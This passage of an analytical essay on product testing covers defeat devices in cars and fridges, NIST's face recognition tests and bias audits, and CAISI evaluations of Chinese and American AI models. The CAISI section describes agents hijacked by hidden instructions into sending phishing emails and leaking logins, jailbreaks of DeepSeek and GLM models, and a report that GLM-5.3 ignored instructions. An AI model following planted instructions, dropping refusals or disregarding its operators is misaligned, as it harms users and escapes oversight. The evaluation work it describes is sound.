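ICCT (2017) found that the gap also grew in the United States and Japan, but more slowly than in Europe. The group partly credited independent American checks of cars on the road for the slower growth, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). Those checks had not caught Volkswagen, but repeating the official test can still expose a manufacturer that reports implausible fuel figures.

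Europe began using a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. The new test reduced the gap between official emissions and emissions on the road from 33 to 8 per cent in 2018, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024). Between 2018 and 2022, official emissions fell by 7.3 per cent, but emissions on the road fell by only 2.3 per cent. These changes widened the gap to about 14 per cent (1.08 × 0.977 ÷ 0.927 ≈ 1.14), which matches the figure that Clean Energy Wire (2024) reported. Within four years, the gap had regained about 6 of the 25 percentage points that the new test had removed, or almost a quarter.

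### A refrigerator with the door shut

In 2010 the Australian consumer association CHOICE tested the energy use of a large LG refrigerator. The label listed 738 kilowatt-hours a year, but CHOICE measured 876, or 19 per cent more, according to the trade journalist Avenell.

CyberShack's *LG To Compensate Consumers* explains that the refrigerator had an energy-saving mode that came on when nobody had opened the door for a long time. A door staying shut that long is rare in a family kitchen but normal in a laboratory test. CHOICE's *LG fridges* acknowledged that the mode saved energy while the owner was on holiday, but found that it also caused large temperature swings in the freezer, which could harm food quality.

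LG's intentions are harder to judge than Volkswagen's. A mode for long absences has a legitimate use, and LG's marketing director said the company had not deliberately broken the law. But Dynamic Business reported that Australia had banned such devices since 2007, and the label was wrong whatever LG intended.

In a court-enforceable undertaking published by the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer commission, LG agreed to keep offering compensation, to switch off energy-saving features during tests and to test at least one model from each family of refrigerators. The regulator did not have to settle the question of intent to get these commitments. Buyers of the most recently labelled models could choose a rebate of A$331.20, a refund or a replacement. LG had given similar undertakings over air conditioners in 2006, but these did not prevent another wrong label.

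### A vacuum cleaner with an empty bag

In Dyson's case the regulator's protocol was at fault. From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the European Union had to carry an energy label based on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, argued that this favoured rivals whose machines work less well as the bag fills. EU law required labels to describe energy consumption "during use".

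The General Court of the European Union rejected Dyson's case in 2015. A higher court sent it back, and in November 2018 the General Court annulled the labelling rules. The court's *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling* (2018) explains that the European Commission should have measured performance in conditions "as close as possible to actual conditions of use". This meant testing with some dust in the container, as far as the results would still be scientifically valid.

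The European court made realistic testing a condition of the label's validity, a legal requirement that the American cigarette ratings did not have. But its ruling also removed the label. ProductIP's *Vacuum cleaners energy labelling annulled effective immediately* (2019) told manufacturers that vacuum cleaners could not have an energy label until new rules came into force, which left buyers without even the flawed comparison they had before.

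### Which remedies work

Buying cars anonymously would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the software that detected the test was in the cars that customers bought. CHOICE buys its refrigerators in shops, but a product that can detect a test will do so no matter who bought it, so the tester also has to change the test conditions.

The EPA adopted this approach a week after its notice to Volkswagen. It told all carmakers that it would add tests to find defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). CARB also announced enhanced tests for diesels. Less than six weeks later, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in its larger engines, but the company at first denied it. The timing suggests that the added tests helped, though the regulators also knew by then which manufacturer to suspect.

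European regulators considered making the test less predictable by generating a random speed schedule for each laboratory test or by measuring emissions on the road. With a random schedule, testers could control temperature and other conditions, but the software could still detect that the steering wheel never moved. A road test removes most such clues. The EU had added a road limit for air pollutants by 2017.

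Road results vary much more than laboratory ones. On the motorway route, the Jetta emitted 0.41 grams of NOx per kilometre on one run and 0.81 on the other, when it met rush-hour traffic and was also burning soot out of its filter. A regulator that wants to penalise a company therefore has to allow a generous margin, so road tests can easily catch a car that emits 20 times the limit but may miss one that exceeds it by 20 per cent. A bad road result also does not prove that a car has a defeat device. Even the BMW emitted ten times the limit on the mountain road, and Yacobucci noted that ICCT had found high emissions in other diesels from makers that nobody had accused of cheating at the time.

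Penalties had not deterred Volkswagen. In 1998, eight years before its engineers began work on their defeat device, Honda paid $267 million and Ford paid $7.8 million over alleged defeat devices. American law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each car sold without a valid certificate, or $18 billion for 480,000 cars. An internal presentation in April 2014 covered the possible fines, but the company kept the secret for another 16 months. It eventually agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of a multi-billion-dollar settlement over the cars. A large fine does little to deter a company that expects to pass every test, so regulators also have to make detection more likely.

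Measuring cars throughout their working lives removes the separate test. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry on-board meters that record fuel consumption, and manufacturers have had to disclose the data, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2026) used readings from about 8 million cars. ICCT's 2024 paper of the same title had proposed using such readings to correct manufacturers' official figures from 2027 and to print realistic fuel consumption on the label. A manufacturer would then gain little from a car that saved fuel only in the laboratory. But the meters record only fuel, so they would not have revealed Volkswagen's NOx emissions. Regulators also still need independent checks that the meters are accurate.

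## NIST's face recognition tests

NIST runs each developer's face recognition software on photographs that the developer never sees, then publishes the error rates under the developer's name. The American emissions test, by contrast, had a public speed schedule, which allowed Volkswagen's engineers to program a car to recognise the test.

NIST's face recognition programme is the closest precedent in the American government for CAISI's tests of named AI models. It has included searches of photo databases since 2002. It was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, when NIST split off the tests of software that analyses images in other ways, such as estimating a person's age.

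Face recognition software converts a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, then compares two such lists to produce a similarity score. Verification compares two photographs to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches a database for a face, as when police have a photograph of a suspect but no name.

### A signed agreement and hidden images

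Developers volunteer for the tests, which are free. To enter the identification test, they sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). They agree that NIST will publish all their results by name, and they give up any right to make a claim against NIST over the test. They cannot withdraw once NIST has received their software. In return, NIST keeps the software confidential and uses it only for the test. A company therefore accepts publication before anyone knows the result, which avoids most of the arguments that section 6(b) was meant to settle. The disadvantage is that NIST cannot test a company that refuses to sign.

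The developer sends a compiled library, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. The library has to respond to a fixed set of commands so that NIST can run every entry in the same way. NIST first runs it on a few sample images to check that the output matches the output from the developer's computers. NIST then measures the library's speed and, if it is fast enough, runs the full test.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains the rules that protect the images. NIST supplies no training photographs, and the software may not learn from the images it processes or contact another computer. If NIST detects an attempt to contact one, it stops all tests of the responsible organisation's software and deletes the reports.

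NIST also limited each developer to one entry every four months, partly to slow down tuning to the test data. A developer can do this tuning without seeing the test photographs, by making small changes to the software, submitting each version and keeping the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes will help only by chance on these particular photographs, so hidden data become less useful each time a developer learns a score.

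The test has run continuously since 2017, and NIST reissues its tables as new entries finish testing. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) was the sixteenth edition in about two years. It reports that measured error rates fell substantially after NIST replaced its collection of police mugshots with one whose identity labels were much more reliable. Some of the errors previously attributed to the algorithms had been clerical mistakes in NIST's records. Developers could not easily have discovered this because they could not look at the photographs.

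### How a threshold trades one error for another

Patrick Grother, the computer scientist who administers the tests, told Route Fifty (*How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018) that a single percentage cannot express the accuracy of face recognition. The software can make two kinds of mistake. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people in which the software wrongly finds a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person in which it fails to find one.

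Both rates depend on the threshold, the lowest similarity score that the software counts as a match. In this invented example, a tester runs the software on 1,000,000 pairs of photographs that show different people and 10,000 pairs that show the same person.

| Threshold | Different people matched | False match rate | Same person missed | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.2% |
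| 0.6 | 100 | 0.01% | 60 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.001% | 200 | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 99 per cent of the false matches but makes the software miss ten times as many true ones. For a phone this may be a good trade, since the owner can try again and a thief should not get in. A large database also needs a strict threshold, because comparing one face with a million strangers would produce about ten false matches even at a false match rate of 0.001 per cent.

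The effect is just as large in real tests. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) had a Microsoft algorithm search a database of 12 million people. It failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45 per cent of searches. NIST then set a threshold at which only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the database would produce a match. At that threshold, the same algorithm missed 15.8 per cent of the people it should have found, which is 35 times the earlier rate, and Microsoft could truthfully have advertised either figure.

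### What improved after 2013

In 2018 NIST exactly repeated a test from 2013, searching for mugshots in a database of 1.6 million people. The best algorithm of 2013, from the Japanese company NEC, failed to put the right person among its first 20 candidates in 2.9 per cent of searches. The best of 2018 failed in 0.15 per cent, about a twentieth as often. With a strict threshold the improvement was proportionally smaller, from 9.7 to 1.6 per cent. By 2018 at least 28 developers had algorithms that did better than the best of 2013.

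Grother and colleagues attribute these gains to convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from very large numbers of images. They also say that NIST's public tests have helped the field improve. But between similar NIST tests in 2010 and 2013, NEC reduced its misses by only about 30 per cent, and the other active developers reduced theirs by around 10 per cent. Publishing results by name cannot alone explain the much larger gains that followed. Much of the early research on neural networks also used other public benchmarks, which NIST considered too easy.

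The tests probably did more to spread the improvement than to cause it. Police forces could see from the tables that software they had bought a few years earlier was obsolete, and developers could see how far they had fallen behind. Nobody can say how much of the progress the tests caused, because there is no comparable industry without such tests to measure against.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

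In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, published in December 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka examined whether the errors fell equally on different groups of people. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots and pictures from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

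False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Rates were generally two to five times higher for women than for men, and were also higher for children and old people. Differences in false non-match rates were much smaller, usually less than a factor of three.

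These differences matter because almost every system applies one threshold to everybody. If a threshold gives one false match in 100,000 comparisons for Eastern Europeans, a group with 100 times the rate gets one in 1,000. A false match may let an impostor through a passport gate, or lead to a false accusation in a search for suspects. But in many police searches, the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, and an officer decides whether any of them is the right person. False match rates then matter much less than the officer's judgement, which NIST did not test.

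The algorithms also differed greatly. Several from China gave low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces used in training matters, though NIST did not investigate causes. In identification tests, NIST detected no demographic difference in false matches for some developers' algorithms, including those of the French company Idemia. Buyers need results for the particular algorithm they use, and NIST refused to average results across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

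Both sides of the political argument cited the study. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies that sell such systems, cited a Washington think tank's analysis titled "The Critics Were Wrong". According to its subtitle, NIST's data showed that the best algorithms were "Neither Racist Nor Sexist". Critics cited the study as evidence of widespread bias. They were right about most of the algorithms, though the industry's claim was defensible for some of the best ones.

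Biometric Update's *NIST rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition* describes a US House committee hearing in early 2020 on face recognition at the border. NEC's newest algorithm was the most accurate in the 2019 study on many measures, but a border official testified that his agency had been using an older version. A committee member who looked up NEC in NIST's tables could easily have read results for software that no traveller had encountered. NIST agreed to run continuing tests for the agency.

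The study also led NIST to change developers' incentives. NIST had given developers demographic results since 2017, but their main incentive was still to reduce total misses. It said it would start to report accuracy in a way that encouraged equal false match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, now lists each algorithm's best and worst group and the ratio between them. At least one company, Paravision, competes on this measure. Its *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* advertises the lowest worst-case false match rate in the world as of June 2023. This shows that a published measure attracts vendors' attention, but it doesn't show how much the typical gap has narrowed.

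### Gender Shades

Outside researchers had raised the question of bias before NIST's study. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. Customers used all three over the internet, so the researchers did not need the companies' permission.

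Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. The table shows the percentage of each group that the software got wrong in spring 2017.

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
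|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The three products were right for 88 to 94 per cent of the faces overall, but they did badly on darker-skinned women. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so picture quality might have explained the difference. The researchers checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on the other groups.

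Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether naming the companies had made a difference (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, to no more than about 3 per cent for Microsoft and about 17 per cent for the other two. The repeat test also covered two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 per cent.

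The unnamed companies' results in 2018 were similar to the named companies' results in 2017, which suggests that being named prompted the named companies to act. Chance cannot explain Amazon's result, because the collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough that chance would move the figure by only five or six points either way. But the researchers did not choose the companies at random. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two companies may also have been improving from a worse start.

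Anyone could also download the parliamentary portraits, so a company could have trained its software on those 1,270 faces and improved its score without the software becoming nearly as accurate on other people. There is no evidence that any company did this. If one had, a test on new, hidden photographs like NIST's would have revealed it, but a second test on the same faces could not have.

### Amazon's objection

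Amazon was selling its software, Rekognition, to police forces. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud computing division, AWS, replied in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected that the researchers had tested the wrong function, had not stated their confidence threshold and had used an outdated version.

The first objection was partly right. Guessing someone's sex and recognising who they are use different software, so the error rates did not directly measure how often the police would identify the wrong person. NIST made the same distinction in its 2019 study, and the think tank ITIF (2019) complained that virtually all press coverage of the audit had confused the two. But Amazon also sold the function that the audit tested, and the results were a legitimate finding about it.

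Rekognition gives a confidence score with each answer, and Amazon told police to rely only on matches with at least 99 per cent confidence. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, a sheriff's office that used the software told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." A test at the recommended setting would therefore not have shown the results that at least one police customer was getting. The article also reports that Buolamwini began her reply to Amazon by arguing that even accurate face recognition could be abused.

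Amazon said it had significantly improved Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the test. It said it had run the new version on more than 12,000 photographs, divided equally among six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The new version may well have been better, but Amazon published neither the error rates nor the photographs, and it classified people by ethnicity, not skin colour. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that 26 researchers, including a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, signed a rebuttal of the company's response.

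Much of this dispute was about the test configuration. The researchers could have avoided part of it by printing the version date and threshold beside each result. Testing both the recommended setting and the one customers commonly used would have been better still. NIST could not easily settle the argument because, according to Amazon, Rekognition ran only on Amazon's own computers and nobody could download it to test elsewhere.

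### Software on test and software on sale

NIST's tests are open to a similar objection, because the entries are prototypes that need not be on sale. The test photographs are hidden, so a developer cannot memorise them, but it can still enter better software than it sells. NIST makes this harder by rejecting very slow programs and publishing each one's speed and memory use. It also tells organisations that use face recognition to measure their own system on their own images. Crash-test bodies could not reasonably ask car buyers to do the same with their cars.

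Developers also choose whether to take part. NIST acknowledged in 2018 that several companies claiming to offer face recognition had not. Developers that enter cannot withdraw a poor result, but if they submit something better, NIST moves the older entry from the main page to an archive. Participation has still become very wide. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by the Lithuanian participant Neurotechnology, counted 451 developers in the results of October 2026. Staying out is probably a disadvantage when so many competitors can show buyers their scores.

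Vendors now routinely use the scores in their marketing. ROC (2025) advertised itself as the top American vendor in the rankings. Biometric Update reports in *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* that Paravision claimed the best overall result of any vendor from the Americas or Europe. NIST allows companies to use their results freely if they state that the results are not an endorsement, whereas Consumer Reports forbids such use and Stiftung Warentest charges for it.

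A ranking can make a small difference look important, much as the cigarette figures did. The table gives false non-match rates from October 2026, as Neurotechnology reported them.

| Photographs compared | False match rate allowed | Best developer | Median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photograph with border photograph | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
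| Border photograph with border photograph | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph with unsupervised kiosk photograph | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

By choosing the best developer over the median one, a buyer would avoid only 24 misses in 10,000 comparisons with mugshots, but almost 1,000 with kiosk photographs. A vendor's rank on mugshots therefore matters much less than its rank on kiosk photographs, yet the vendor can advertise whichever is higher.

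NIST's hidden photographs come from images that government agencies already hold, which also limits what it can test. Grother has said NIST would like to test selfies and scans of driving licences but cannot get suitable data, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. Companies use these kinds of images to check new customers online. In August 2025 NIST stopped accepting entries for several weeks while it replaced its computers and added new datasets, and by January 2026 it was publishing updated rankings again.

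NIST has also announced an AI Technology Evaluation that would use hidden data to test models that interpret images and text. The first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside organisations can contribute private datasets and learn how leading models do on them, which could ease the shortage of test material. Models that run only on their developers' computers, as Rekognition did, would still be a problem, because a tester would have to send the hidden questions to the company, which could keep a copy.

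## CAISI reports on Chinese and American models

NIST gives the same face recognition test to every developer that enters, whatever its country, and publishes the results in tables. CAISI, which tests AI models within NIST, has published a series of reports on Chinese models since September 2025, with American models as the standard of comparison.

### Who chose the subjects

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. The plan also directs CAISI to work with leading American developers, according to NIST's list of the center's updates.

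CAISI's remit treats American and "adversary" systems differently on behaviour. It covers the capabilities of both, but NIST mentions security vulnerabilities and foreign influence only in connection with adversaries' systems.

| Main subject | Published | American models compared | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Following malicious instructions, answering harmful requests, repeating government narratives |
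| Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Repeating government narratives |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | None |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, several versions of Opus, Mythos Preview | Following malicious instructions, answering harmful requests |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI (joint report with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Leading closed models | Whether safeguards stopped the model from attempting cyberattacks |

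OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos. The behavioural tests changed from one report to the next, so readers cannot track a behaviour across the series the way they can track capability.

The Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the models' internal numbers, called weights, and anyone can download and run them. CAISI can therefore obtain these models much as a product tester buys goods anonymously. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers. Kimi K3 was an exception, because the two institutes tested it before Moonshot AI released the weights. The leading American models run only on computers their developers control, and CAISI reached them through cloud services.

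### Following malicious instructions

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as an email account. NIST defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent do something harmful.

CAISI tested whether agents based on DeepSeek and American models could be hijacked in a simulated environment. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. This ratio could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 per cent against 5 per cent, which are very different risks for a company choosing a model. The newer and more capable V3.1 did worse than R1-0528, which was the most secure of the three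 DeepSeek models.

NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a later version of the test in more detail. CAISI gave each agent invented emails, calendar events and documents, and hid attacks in them designed to make the agent perform one of four malicious tasks. It tried 31 attacks publicly available online, picked the most effective one for each model, task and hiding place, and measured how often that attack worked in a separate set of scenarios. Without the separate set, the reported rate would be too high, because the best result among 31 attacks is usually partly due to chance.

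None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. But Z.ai could have trained the model to resist attacks that were already public, so CAISI's second test is more informative. In that test, an automated system repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so it supports a much narrower conclusion than the first.

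CAISI's 2025 report may not explain the improvement since DeepSeek's poor result. The better result came from a different company, and any developer that wants customers to use its agents has its own reasons to prevent hijacking.

### Answering harmful requests

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to answer when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

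To evaluate GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests for hacking help, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Another language model judged whether each reply fully complied. CAISI also measured what share of the relevant keywords each reply contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then supply nothing useful. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed.

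CAISI also gave the models ten longer tasks that were dangerous but not worded maliciously. The tasks involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, although a tester that had used only the 30 requests from the first test would have reported fairly good safeguards. Ten tasks are few, but the contrast suggests that GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly malicious wording, which a hacker can easily leave out.

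GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show whether the detailed answers would be useful as instructions.

The test configuration favoured the American models in one respect. CAISI tested their public versions, which include system-level safeguards such as separate programs that screen requests, but it tested the Chinese models with only the refusals that their developers had trained into them. This is the right comparison for someone who downloads a Chinese model, since the download doesn't include such safeguards. It may be wrong for someone who uses Z.ai's online service, and CAISI acknowledged that tests of that service could give different results. CAISI also pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight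 model can remove its refusals, so CAISI's figures show only how easy the model is to misuse through the wording of requests.

The joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), has less on behaviour. It found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks, but gave no refusal rate. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the report cannot show whether the public versions of those models would have refused.

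CAISI assessed the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 in September 2026, and other testers have found weak safeguards in its successor, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so the Claude result needs independent confirmation. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 did not measure that tendency.

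### Repeating government narratives

CAISI also asked models politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. In the first report, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did.

The underlying rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. Someone asking in English would therefore notice a much smaller difference than "four times as many" suggests.

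NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. An answer that endorses one of four talking points about an event scores 25 per cent. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese score doesn't show what share of the answers contained propaganda, because every answer might have endorsed about a quarter of the talking points, or a quarter of the answers might have endorsed all of them. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the first report, and it warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

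CAISI called this a measure of censorship, but it captures only one kind. A model that refuses to discuss a massacre endorses no talking points, so it would presumably score better than one that gives a mostly accurate account but repeats a single official claim. Refusals and evasions are common. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 base model gave complete answers to 52 per cent of its sensitive questions in Chinese, and the original R1 to only 30 per cent. R1-0528 gave more stock answers resembling party statements, which agrees with CAISI's finding that it was among the most censored models CAISI had tested. China Media Project published its results three months before CAISI's first report.

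*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared R1 with an OpenAI model before CAISI did. The researchers asked both models 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, each in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. A language model scored the 7,200 answers against a rubric, and human annotators also contributed. The results differed significantly between models and between languages.

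Evidence about the effect of language is conflicting. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, in which questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same answers as questions in Mandarin. That test counted refusals as well as official narratives, which may explain much of the disagreement, because a model questioned in English could avoid the question without endorsing party claims.

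There is therefore good evidence for CAISI's basic finding that these Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's claims more than American models do. But all the talking points in the test came from that government. Models from any country might repeat their own government's misleading claims, and CAISI's test could not detect this in an American model.

### The eight-month estimate

CAISI's best-known capability finding is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains how it reached this figure. CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model gets the question right is

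1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

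DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is lower, mainly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on a public science test, where Opus 4.6 scored 72. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Private questions are harder to train on, so CAISI's estimate is more convincing on this point.

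The result also depends on the weights. CAISI weighted five fields equally, though two of them had only one test each in this evaluation. Those two tests, of hacking and abstract reasoning, carried two-fifths of the weight, and V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on both. CAISI also estimated its hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

Estimates from outside CAISI are mostly a little lower, though they cover only hacking. UK AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap for GLM-5.3 using an index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with an American model from December 2025 on overall ability and with one from February 2026 on hacking. The eight-month figure describes one model on one set of tests, and the gap varies by field.

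Small changes in setup can also shift a score. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.2 got 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint report on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 got 32 per cent. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network.

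### Cost comparisons and the case for CAISI

The first report's announcement claimed that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". This claim rested on one American model, GPT-5 mini, which cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 tests, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) also noted. The comparison shows that DeepSeek was not the best value, but it does not show that comparable American models were cheaper in general.

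CAISI was more careful the next time. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. The comparison used the developers' list prices and counted only tasks that both models had solved, so it left out money spent on failed attempts.

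This result is also good evidence of CAISI's honesty, because it contradicted the impression its first report had given. GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking is similar evidence. CAISI says it fixed its set of tests for V4 Pro in advance, rather than choosing them by their results. It used the developers' recommended settings and first reproduced some of their published scores to check that it was running the models properly. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's own instructions for mathematics questions, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them.

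The GLM-5.2 report also prints Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's results. Z.ai ranked the model's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI reported that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Printing the claims gives readers the developer's view, but it is not the same as giving the developer advance notice.

A developer would find the behavioural tests especially hard to challenge, because the hijacking scenarios, hacking requests and biological questions are all private. There are good reasons to keep them private, since published questions would help developers train for the test and some might help criminals. But secrecy also hides mistakes, as it hid NIST's wrongly labelled mugshots for years. CAISI could reduce this risk by letting an outside body check a sample of the questions and scores.

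### The Commerce Secretary's statement

NIST's announcement of the first report began with a political statement by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The first claim was true of some abilities. In CAISI's tests, the best American model scored 73.5 per cent on one set of hacking tasks and V3.1 scored 40 per cent, but on a broad test of knowledge the scores were 90.2 and 89.0. The second claim went well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, and those tests cannot show whether a French or Canadian model is dangerous.

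During the AD-X2 affair, a Commerce Secretary attacked his laboratory's results because they hurt a manufacturer. Lutnick wanted to promote results that helped American companies, but this too can damage a tester's reputation. A foreign buyer who reads the statement first has reason to wonder whether CAISI could have published a result that embarrassed the department. The German constitutional court requires official product information to be factual and restrained, a rule that would probably have kept the second claim out of the announcement.

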